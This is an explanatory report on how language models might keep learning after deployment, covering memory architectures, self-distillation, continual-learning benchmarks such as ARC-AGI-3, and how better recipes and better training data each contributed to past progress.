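*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) adds a small neural network to a language model and keeps training that network during use, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Ordinary attention handles the most recent text, and the small network acts as a memory for earlier text.

For each token, the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v. The memory M has to produce the value when it receives the key. Its error is the squared distance between what it produces and the value:

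ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

The memory's weights then change according to two formulas:

Sₜ = ηₜ × Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ × ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) × Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ is large when the new text differs from what the memory has stored, so it serves as a measure of surprise. θ sets how far a surprise moves the weights. η sets how much of an earlier surprise carries forward, so the text just after a surprising passage is also partly remembered. α sets how much the memory forgets at each step. The model learns during ordinary training to set all three based on the text.

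For example, suppose a memory has a single weight of 1, meaning one line per invoice, and is corrected to 2 for the freight customer's invoice. With a key of 1, the gradient is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. If θ is 0.25 and the other two settings are zero, the weight rises to 1.5. The same correction is less surprising the second time, with a gradient of −1, so the weight rises only to 1.75.

The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and trained on 30 billion tokens. It averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for an ordinary model of the same size and 51.4% for the best rival design. The difference was much bigger on long texts. In one test of finding a single fact among 16,000 tokens, a version of Titans succeeded 95.2% of the time, while three other designs that compress earlier text never did. The memory also stays the same size however much the model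 reads, whereas an ordinary model's working memory grows with its context.

This would help the wholesaler during a long day's work, but probably not the next day. A later paper, *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), classifies memories of this kind as a form of in-context learning, because what they learn disappears with the context. A provider could presumably save each customer's memory network overnight, but it would then have to run a different network for every customer. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that this undermines the savings from processing many users together.

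Such a memory also may not get better with experience. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design from its description because Google had not published the code. They trained a small version on news articles, then froze everything except the memory and kept training. Over 50 passes, its accuracy at filling in hidden words changed only in the fourth decimal place, and after that it slowly fell. They suspect that the frozen parts, which produce the keys and values, no longer suited the changed memory.

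The models tested were weak, with an accuracy of about 5.5%, so the result is not strong evidence about large models. The memory was useful, though, since removing it lowered accuracy to 5.2%. It seems to have helped the model connect separate pieces of one text, which is easier than improving from one month to the next.

### Layers that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* points out that a standard language model works at only two speeds. Attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing after the session, while the layers that store what the model learned in training stay fixed afterward. The paper's own model, HOPE, adds parts that update at some of the speeds in between.

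HOPE replaces each of those fixed layers with a chain of blocks. A block with chunk size C keeps its weights constant for C tokens, then makes one update based on all of them:

θ_new = θ_old − Σ ηₜ × ∇L(θ_old; xₜ), summed over the last C tokens

L is the training error, for instance in predicting the next token, and η sets the step size. Suppose three blocks had chunk sizes of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens. The fastest block would change after every correction from the accountant, and the slowest after every hundred corrections, or about once a fortnight.

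If later work overwrites the freight rule in the fast block, a slower block may still contain it. Training also links the blocks' starting values, so the rule can return to the fast block. Behrouz and colleagues argue that this loop makes important knowledge hard to lose. HOPE also replaces attention with a modified Titans memory, which adjusts how it forms its keys, values and learning rates as it processes text.

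The largest HOPE model trained from scratch has 1.3 billion weights and used 100 billion tokens of training data. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, it beat ordinary models on standard language tests but was worse at recalling details from short texts. For the continual learning tests, the researchers mostly used a hybrid. They kept the attention of an existing Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, replaced its fixed layers with multi-speed blocks, and trained it on another 15 billion tokens.

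The hybrid learned to sort text into categories that were introduced a few at a time, and it was more accurate than other continual-learning methods or a model given the examples in its context. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. A model using ordinary in-context learning lost most of its Manchu after learning Kalamang. A model with blocks that updated at three different speeds did almost as well as if it had learned only one language.

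Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea was not new and that the researchers are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Transformer adds that Google did not test whether HOPE could acquire new skills in real-world settings. Translating Kalamang is arguably a new skill, so the tests cover a little more than forgetting. But the researchers chose and prepared the material, which an ordinary user, such as a wholesaler's accountant, would not do. Liu's main complaint is that all such systems depend on people to choose and prepare what they learn from. He thinks a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from its experience and work out what problem it was facing.

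Liu also warns that when several learning systems run at once, it is hard to tell which one caused an error. The roboticist Chris Paxton called HOPE "far from use on anything more than toy tasks", citing models of 760 million to 1.3 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight hybrid weakens this objection slightly, though it is still far smaller than a leading model. HOPE would also be harder to serve than Titans, since almost all of its weights can change in each user's session. When asked, Behrouz said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

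A related design separates fast from slow learning more completely. Leiphone's *强化学习大本营新作*, an article from September 2026, describes FAME, a system by University of Alberta researchers in which one learner quickly learns the current task and another gradually merges the results into long-term knowledge. Before each task, a statistical test determines whether the fast learner should start from the long-term knowledge, from the previous task or from random values. This addresses the problem that old knowledge can hinder new learning, which the designs above leave aside. FAME outperformed competing methods on Atari games and simulated robot tasks, but the researchers did not apply it to language models.

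### Updating a few slots

In the toy invoicing model, the correction did damage because it changed w₁, which every invoice uses, as well as w₂, which only the freight customer's invoices use. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) describes a way to find the equivalent of w₂ in a real model.

The method uses a language model with memory layers, which are large tables of slots. Each token draws on only a few slots. The developer looks for slots that the new text uses often and other text uses rarely. The formula for this is TF-IDF, which search engines have long used to find the distinctive words in a document. In its standard form, it multiplies how often the new text uses a slot by the logarithm of how rare that slot is elsewhere.

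For example, suppose the accountant's corrections use one slot 40 times, and only 1 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text uses it. Its score is 40 × log(1,000/1), or about 276. Another slot is used 60 times in the corrections but also in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches, so its score is 60 × log(1,000/900), or about 6. Training then changes only the high-scoring slots.

On questions about facts, this method gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than either ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models, which matters because few released models have them. The adapted models learned quickly and forgot little, whereas ordinary fine-tuning taught them less and badly damaged their performance on school mathematics problems. In the same paper, choosing memory slots by how much they affect the model's predictions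 preserved more old knowledge when the new text gave only a weak signal.

The freight rule is a fact about one customer, so it suits this method well. But a firm can already handle facts by retrieving a document, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. A skill that depends on judgement is a harder case, and it may not be confined to a few slots.

### Training on what the model knew during the session

By Monday afternoon, the model has the corrections in its context and prepares the correct invoices. *On-policy self-distillation* uses that model to train the one that will be used on Tuesday without those corrections in its context.

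The same model acts as both student and teacher. As the student, it receives an invoicing task without the corrections and writes an invoice. As the teacher, it receives the task, the corrections and the student's invoice. It then assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the student's invoice, rather than writing its own. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

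Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derive this loss:

L = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) × log [p(v | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / q(v | x, c, y₍<ₜ₎)]

Here x is the task, c is the extra context and y₍<ₜ₎ is what the student has written before position t. The student's probability for token v is p, and the teacher's is q. The inner sum covers the whole vocabulary, the outer sum covers every position in the attempt, and training averages the result over attempts. The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The researchers got the best results with a variant that swaps p and q.

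Suppose the student reaches the point where the invoice either starts a freight line or goes straight to the total. It gives the freight line a probability of 5% and the total 95%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. This position adds

0.05 × log(0.05/0.90) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.10) ≈ 2.0

to the loss. The customer's address adds almost nothing, because the corrections do not affect it and both roles predict the same tokens. A single attempt therefore shows where the correction matters, whereas RLVR would give the whole invoice one pass or fail. The method also needs no program to grade the invoice and no group of attempts to compare.

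Supervised fine-tuning would instead train the model to reproduce a correct invoice that somebody else wrote, including wording and layout that have nothing to do with freight. Wherever the invoice differs from what the model would have written, training changes the weights and may damage something else the model has learned. In self-distillation, the student generates the text itself and the teacher is nearly the same model, so most positions in the text require little change to the weights.

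Shenfeld and colleagues measured this on a task that required choosing the right software tool for a request. Fine-tuning on worked answers moved the model's predictions 1.26 units from the original model's, on the same kind of scale as the loss above. The teacher's predictions were only 0.68 units away. The teacher solved every example, compared with 42% for the model without help, though this is less surprising because the teacher was given a correct answer. The smaller distance fits the finding in *RL's Razor* that models forget less when training shifts their predictions less.

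A model with 7 billion weights was then trained on tool use, science questions and medical questions, one after another. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training moved on to the next. With self-distillation, the model kept all three skills and lost little of its general ability, although some forgetting remained.

Another experiment is closer to the wholesaler's problem. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, which the model had never seen. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens, as much text as the accountant writes in two months. The researchers compared several ways of teaching them to the model, testing it with both direct questions and questions that depended on the new facts without mentioning them.

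| Method | Direct questions fully correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation worked almost as well as having the article in the context, which suggests that a model can absorb a modest amount of text into its weights. But the researchers had expanded the articles into questions and answers totaling about five times the original length, in which a single fact could come up repeatedly, whereas the accountant states most rules once.

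The jump from 9% to 80% shows how much the form of the training data matters, which is why having models write their own training data is attractive. After each session, the wholesaler's model could turn the accountant's remarks into practice questions, such as what an invoice for this customer should contain. The questions would have to be accurate, though, and the model that wrote Yang and colleagues' synthetic documents sometimes made things up.

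### Early mistakes and unreliable teachers

Self-distillation works less well once the student has made a mistake. If the student writes an invoice total that leaves out the freight charge, the teacher can only assign probabilities to ways of continuing that wrong invoice, even though it has the correct rule.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured a similar problem by having a teacher model finish a student model's attempts from different points. As the student's part grew longer, the share of correct endings fell from 82% to 29%. The share that ended with the student's own wrong answer rose from 1% to 35%, so the teacher was often following the student's mistake. Yet when the researchers asked the teacher to point out errors, 73% to 81% of the errors it flagged were real, even as its endings got worse.

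The decline may be smaller in self-distillation, because the teacher there has the right answer in its context and this teacher did not. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) also cites work in which a teacher's guidance gets worse as a student's attempts move away from what the teacher would write.

One possible fix, which Patel mentions in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is for the teacher to rewrite the student's attempt from the error onwards. Other fixes cut attempts short or let the teacher step in while the student is writing. The problem may hardly matter for a task as short as an invoice, but a week-long project gives the student many chances to go wrong early.

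The teacher also has to change at the right pace. A frozen teacher becomes outdated as the student learns, but one that follows the student too closely picks up the student's errors and teaches them back. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) found that the most reliable approach was to update the teacher at intervals and freeze it in between. It also found that training on the model's written reasoning as well as its answers could hurt performance on long mathematics and science problems, because the student also learned the wrong turns and needless checks in the reasoning. Training on the reasoning did help with tool use, which is probably closer to preparing invoices.

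*iSDFT* (2026) criticises the basic method for treating the teacher's predictions as the complete answer, when they could be used as a hint about which direction to update the model. Copying them fully gives the most plasticity but may reduce stability.

Researchers also disagree about whether the student needs to keep writing new attempts. Shenfeld and colleagues got worse results when they trained the student on text the teacher had written. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that attempts collected once from the original student often work better than fresh ones. Both findings can be right if who wrote the attempts matters more than when they were written. A provider could then train its released model overnight on the records it already has of what the model wrote for customers.

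A more basic limit is that the student learns only what the teacher infers from the context. If the model wrongly infers that every foreign customer wants freight listed separately, self-distillation will train that rule into the weights. Small models make poor teachers for the same reason. On science questions, a model with 3 billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, while a 7-billion-weight model did four points better and a 14-billion-weight model seven points better. Leading models might gain more, though results from three model sizes are limited evidence for that.

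The method takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times the training time, which seems manageable. The supply of good examples is a bigger obstacle. In these experiments the teacher saw expert answers or reliable articles, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from users' conversations to future work. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant called SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback such as error messages. An accountant's comment is similar feedback, but it is less reliably accurate than a program's error message and may not refer to one identifiable attempt.

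### Practice in a simulation the model builds

Self-distillation lets a model learn more from each real correction. Patel also proposes that the model create extra practice for itself, which he calls "dreaming". After a week at the wholesaler, the model would write a program that simulates the firm, with invented customers and orders and a check on each invoice. It would then attempt thousands of invoices in the simulation and update its weights by reinforcement learning.

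Patel says this is much more speculative than self-distillation, and he gives no example of it working for office jobs. The evidence for it comes from programs like EfficientZero, which train inside a learned version of a game. The real game produces a score, so the program can compare its simulation with the actual result. At the wholesaler, the model would have to write its own tests based on its interpretation of the rules. If it had the freight rule wrong, the tests would be wrong too, and it would repeat the mistake thousands of times while passing every one.

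The proposal looks more promising where the model can copy something exactly, such as how the invoicing software responds to each click, than where it has to predict a customer's reaction. Patel expects models to build accurate copies of office software themselves once they are good enough at coding.

### What companies already use

Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, can keep learning after release because it pools requests from all its users. In a twentieth of a second, it receives as many requests as the accountant makes corrections in a month.

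The shared model learns what programmers tend to accept. If one firm lists freight separately and thousands of others do not, a model trained this way would mostly learn not to list it separately, unless the request showed which firm it came from. The model might adapt to a convention visible in the surrounding code, but it can learn little from accepted edits about why a firm works as it does or whom to ask about an exception. Patel says no online system has yet learned different things for different users.

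Retraining the shared model more often would not change this. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short essay, describes a hypothetical in which Anthropic adds successful sessions with its coding tool to the training data for a new model every month. According to the essay, this might produce very good coding agents, but each would still start without knowing the state of a particular user's project, because that information exists only in the context.

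| Method | What changes | Learning signal | Scale shown | Still unproven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titans | A small added memory | Error in matching values to keys | 760 million weights | Improvement across sessions |
| HOPE | Layers, at different speeds | Mainly next-token error | 1.3 billion weights from scratch, 8 billion as a hybrid | Learning skills from unprepared experience |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | A few slots in memory layers | New facts | Tests of factual questions | Learning skills |
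| On-policy self-distillation | The model's ordinary weights | Its own predictions with extra context | 3 to 14 billion weights, three skills in a row | Months of ordinary users' corrections |
| Cursor Tab | One shared model | Accepted edits | Over 400 million requests a day | Learning each user's job |
| Self-built simulations | The model's weights | Success in invented tasks | Games, with learned simulators | A realistic copy of office work |

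Patel expects these approaches to be combined by the end of 2027. In his scenario, a model works alongside someone for a week, and that person then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If the rating is positive, self-distillation, practice in simulations or some newer method transfers what the model learned into the shared weights. This would give the model far more varied experience than accepted edits do, but a single rating for a week's work could also approve mistakes. An accountant who gave a thumbs up for 50 invoices would be approving any error they had missed in one of them.

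## Testing whether a system learns from experience

A high score after experience may just mean that the model could already do the work. Suppose two companies each offer the wholesaler an invoicing system that is supposed to improve with use. The first system gets 70% of invoices right on the day it arrives and 72% after a month of corrections. The second improves from 40% to 60% over the same month, so it has learned far more, even though its final score is lower.

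### Subtracting what the system already knew

A sound test runs the same system twice on the same series of related tasks. In one run, the system keeps whatever it learns from each task. In the other, the control, the tester resets the system before each task. The difference in score between the two runs is the *gain*. Comparing early tasks with late ones in a single run is less reliable, because the late tasks may be easier or harder.

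The two invoicing systems have gains of 2 and 20 points. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − fresh score) / (maximum score − fresh score)

This gives 2/30, or 7%, for the first system and 20/60, or 33%, for the second. The adjustment stops a test from penalising systems that start well, but it can also overstate their improvement. For example, a system that goes from 90% to 95% has a normalised gain of 50%. The wholesaler can't use either measure to choose a system for this month, since the first still makes fewer mistakes.

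The 2-point gain could also be luck. If the first system attempted 100 invoices once in each run, chance alone would typically move its gain by about 6 points in either direction. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) reduces this noise by averaging five fresh runs and comparing every learning method with that average.

The tasks must also have something in common that the system can discover but could not have known beforehand. In one task from Asawa and colleagues, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for some other products. The agent may make 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of its queries it leaves unused, so an agent that remembers the price formats does better. Halfway through, the table names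 and some column formats change, and the agent has to discard part of what it learned. The wholesaler's rules would also make a good test because nobody could guess them, they apply to many invoices, and they sometimes change.

Gain alone does not show whether the learning lasts. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) measures retention as a half-life, the number of later tasks before accuracy on an earlier task falls below half its original level. With ordinary fine-tuning, the half-life was one or two tasks. The best single remedy raised it to between 4 and 11 tasks, depending on the dataset, and the best combination to between 19 and 44. Accuracy kept falling in every case, so a test that stopped after ten tasks would have missed much of the forgetting.

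The third thing to measure is transfer, which means that learning one task helps with another. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in an environment, has an agent practise two basic tasks before it attempts a harder task related to both. A control agent attempts the harder task without that practice. At the wholesaler, a tester could check whether a model that learned the freight rule from invoices also applies it to quotations.

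To check whether the weights have changed, a tester should then clear the context, delete any notes and test the system again, because only learning stored in the weights would remain.

### Twelve systems on six kinds of work

Asawa and colleagues' benchmark covers six kinds of work. Besides answering the database questions, agents fix problems in one codebase, track radio transmitters, estimate patients' survival from clinical studies, forecast furniture sales and play poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. The researchers tested 12 combinations of a model and a memory method, none of which updated the model's weights, and ran nearly all of them five times.

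The table shows eight of them. The score column shows how far each system got from a fresh GPT-5.4's score towards the maximum, as a share of that distance. A negative score means the system did worse with experience than GPT-5.4 did without any.

| What the system keeps | Model | Score | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
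| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| History condensed by Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Automatically extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $8 |
| A playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15 |

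The simplest method, keeping everything in the context, came first, but its lead is small and the margins of error are several points wide. The figures differ slightly on the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, where Claude Code and the full-history method tie at 24.1%. The evidence against ACE, the most elaborate system, is stronger, because it cost about eight times as much as Gemini 3 Flash with its full history and gained half as much.

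The gains behind the average also varied widely between tasks. The top system gained mainly on sales forecasts, radio transmitters and the database, and very little on the other three. Some of the database gain arose because the control often scored zero, not because the system improved steadily. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which compares the two kinds of run on five series of 100 tasks, found that working through the tasks in sequence generally helped, but that the gains again varied substantially between models and subjects.

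Systems often formed a wrong belief early and stuck to it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong. In the clinical studies, they seem to have followed coincidental patterns. Experts judged that the real pattern was learnable, but no system found it.

Asawa and colleagues also separated the gain on the first task after a change in conditions from the gain on the tasks that followed. The first-task gain shows how much a system carried over, and the later gain shows how quickly it adapted. GPT-5.4 with its full history gained almost nothing on the first task, so it apparently had to learn again after each change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes carried over the most but adapted less well. In accounting, a system like the first would need reminding of old rules whenever the work changed, while one like the second might keep applying a rule that the firm had dropped.

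These results cannot show how far the systems are behind people, because there are no human scores yet. Snorkel AI says work on them has begun for some tasks. In late November 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, and the newest model among them dates from April, so a current model might do much better.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, compares machines with people on 135 small puzzle games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far. All the learning takes place within one game, so for a language model this is a test of in-context learning.

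The test treats actions as the data. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

S = (h/a)²

A machine that takes 20 actions where a person takes 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Testers stop the machine when it has taken five times as many actions as a person. The current rules give extra credit for being up to 15% more efficient than people, although The Decoder reported at launch that there was no such credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a machine that matched people on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 6.7%.

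The human figure, h, is roughly the middle result among the people who finished the level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that some people solved each one. The machine has to match the people who succeeded, which is harder than matching the average participant.

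In March 2026, the best model on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The next releases did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blogger ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. A harness is the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model can still see at each turn. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, while the March setup carried the model's whole reply over to the next turn. The two setups are similar enough to compare the scores roughly.

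A score of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about 26% more actions than people, or that it matched people on many levels and failed others. Either would be an enormous improvement in six months. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In effect, it built a small world model from very little experience. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who also sees a step change in how efficiently the model learns.

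Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that this harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations. The run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The score evidently depends a great deal on how much of its earlier work a model can keep.

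Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and TNW admits to having done so itself. But Sol was tested on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. The 99.9% is relevant to a customer who will use Astra with the kind of memory the adapter provides. Using it to measure progress since March would require a March model's score on the same adapter. ARC Prize also says that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This presumably describes the adapter runs, since it would be hard to reconcile with 62.7%.

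The action count doesn't include reasoning, so a model can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. Astra's standard run on the 55 games that ARC Prize used cost about $470 per game. The human participants received roughly $20 per game, including the bonus for solving it. Astra may need nearly as little experience as people do, but it costs much more per game.

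Some researchers object that the puzzles favour human visual habits, because a person sees a picture whereas a model may receive rows of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the scores depend on perception rather than planning. *ARC-AGI-3* replies that the grid format cannot have held Claude Opus 4.6 back, because the model's score on one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1% when it used a harness from Duke University. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the harness let the model write code to transform earlier frames, which may have supplied the missing perception. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness. The objection is now less pressing, because it could explain the low scores in March but not Astra's high score.

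The designers removed letters, keys and other familiar symbols, but the games are still built around the expectations that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals. The human baseline therefore reflects both people's ability to learn and these expectations, which helped people so much in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues. That seems acceptable for testing whether a machine could learn a job designed by and for people, but it makes the games a poorer measure of learning in general.

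### How tests mislead

The most familiar danger is that the model has already trained on the test. While solving one of ARC Prize's earlier puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours that the benchmark assigns to its numbers, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. Keeping the puzzles secret only partly prevents this, because a laboratory can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on those. ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones, and they refuse to publish official scores on the public set, where a program that replays human moves gets 100%.

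Outsiders still cannot see what a laboratory trained on, so practice on similar games could explain some of the rise in scores since March. Comparing against a control run that starts fresh guards against this better, because a model that already knows the answers does well in both runs and shows little gain. ARC-AGI-3 has no such control and relies on its games being unfamiliar.

Testers can also mistake access to notes for learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks supply a finished record of conversations and then ask questions about it. These benchmarks test whether a system can find and use information, but usually not whether it has become able to do anything new. Even notes from real experience at a firm may help an agent only by giving general advice, such as a reminder to check the total before sending an invoice. If testers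 compared that agent only with one that had no notes, they would wrongly conclude that it had learned the firm's rules. A second control agent, given notes from unrelated work, would guard against this error.

A series of unrelated tasks causes the opposite error, because even a good learner has nothing to carry from one to the next. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding, research and language tasks. It compared controlled series, built so that later tasks could reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, with ordinary series that offered no such guarantee. The systems kept their weights fixed and differed in how they stored experience. The controlled series separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the ordinary series, which hardly distinguished them. On the ordinary series and on new tasks held back for the end,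 memory often helped only a little and sometimes made performance worse.

The order of tasks also affects scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system in *LifeMem* (2026) scored 44.1 when related tasks came one after another and 39.6 when they came in random order. Holding back a few experiences and storing them together recovered almost half of the difference. The wholesaler's invoices do not arrive sorted by rule, so a test that groups them by rule would probably overstate how well a system would handle them in practice.

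Finally, extra computation can look like learning. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) contains 120 series of five assignments from 89 professional roles. Giving agents feedback and a second submission raised the share of completed levels by a median of 5.3 percentage points. But a second submission would probably help some agents even if nobody told them what was wrong with the first. To isolate the effect of the feedback, a tester would have to give the control a second submission with the same budget but no feedback.

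## Separating better learning from better data in past progress

If a model released in 2025 beats one of the same size from 2019, its learning method may get more out of each page, or its developer may have removed spam and duplicate pages from the training text. Only a better learning method would help the wholesaler, whose only training text is the accountant's corrections.

### Two recipes and two corpora

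To tell these explanations apart, a researcher can train models with an old recipe and a new one, each on both an old corpus and a new one, and count how many tokens each of the four combinations needs to reach the same score. The recipe is everything about how a model learns from its text, including the network's design, the rule for updating the weights and settings such as the size of each update.

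The numbers in this example are invented. All four models have the same number of weights, and the target is 60% on some test.

| | Old corpus | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 100 billion tokens | 25 billion tokens |
| New recipe | 80 billion tokens | 20 billion tokens |

The requirement falls from 100 billion tokens for the old model to 20 billion for the new one, a factor of 5. The new corpus accounts for a factor of 4 with either recipe, and the new recipe, which is the only part that reflects better learning, accounts for a factor of 1.25 with either corpus. Someone who compared only the old model with the new one might attribute the whole fivefold reduction to better learning.

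The two factors don't always multiply this simply. If the new recipe needed only 10 billion tokens of the new corpus, it would cut the tokens needed by a factor of 1.25 on old text and 2.5 on new text. The recipe would then help mainly by making better use of good text, and there would be no single correct way to divide the credit between the recipe and the corpus.

Most published estimates of progress count computation instead of tokens, which can give a very different answer. Suppose an old recipe reaches the target with 2 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and a new network design does as well with 1 billion weights on the same text. At six operations per weight for each token, the old and new recipes take:

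6 × 2 billion × 100 billion = 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

6 × 1 billion × 100 billion = 0.6 × 10²¹ operations

The new recipe halves the computation, but the model still needs all 100 billion tokens. In the Chinchilla law, A falls while B and β stay the same. By contrast, the ensembles of Kim and colleagues needed less text but far more computation.

In practice, researchers often know only two of the four results. For example, a commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation. The commenter took this as a sign of better algorithms, though nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus contained about 20 times as much text from books as the open models' corpus. Both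 explanations fit, and nobody in the discussion could point to a run of Gopher's recipe on the open corpus.

### Seven recipes on seven corpora

In September 2026, Patel reported on a much larger grid he had worked on with Jerry Han, a college student. They chose one published recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The first recipe was GPT-2's, and the last was that of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out text likely to improve a model.

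They trained models from scratch with five computing budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations, and looked for the best model size at each. Every run used the same tokenizer and a context window of 2,048 tokens. Because the training text varied, loss on one fixed text would not have been a fair measure, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks.

At the largest budget, changing from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus cut the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12. Changing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Over six years, these reductions average a factor of 1.51 a year for the corpus and 1.24 a year for the recipe.

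These savings are in computation, but they can be roughly converted to tokens. When computation is split optimally between model size and training data, both grow roughly with its square root. The better corpus would then have cut the tokens needed by a factor of about 3.5, and the better recipe by about 1.9. If the recipe mainly allowed smaller models, it saved fewer tokens than this. At 1.9 times every six years, better recipes would take more than 90 years to close the 27,000-fold gap between Olmo 3's training tokens and human words. This is not a forecast, because the people who designed these recipes were not trying to reduce the amount of training text.

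The two savings also overlapped. Multiplying them gives a factor of 44, but changing both recipe and corpus saved only a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 in total. Their effects on benchmark scores looked more independent. In a grid of all 49 combinations at about a third of the largest budget, the sum of a fixed effect for the recipe and another for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. Each combination had only one run, so some of the remaining 12% is noise.

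The main reason for caution is that the runs were small. At 20 tokens per weight, the largest would have trained models with about 290 million weights on 6 billion tokens of text, around a thousandth of what was used to train Olmo 3. A small model can store little, so the choice of training text matters a great deal. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, especially since heavy filtering leaves so little that the developer has to repeat it many times.

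The small scale also hides much of the newer recipes' benefit, because many changes since 2019 keep large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, or let models handle long documents. Patel therefore thinks it would be wrong to conclude that research on models mattered much less than research on data. In his view, research on models mainly made far larger amounts of computation usable.

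Some results were odd. The Pile, a varied corpus that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because those sources help little with English multiple-choice questions. One recipe did better than GPT-2's at smaller budgets but worse at the largest. Patel expects the true uncertainty about recipes to be wider than the error bars, because the experiment tuned few settings besides the size of the updates. A test of coding would probably have given quite different numbers. The classifier that selected text for the newest corpus may also have favoured text that resembles the multiple-choice questions, in which case part of the gain would come from a closer match between training and testing.

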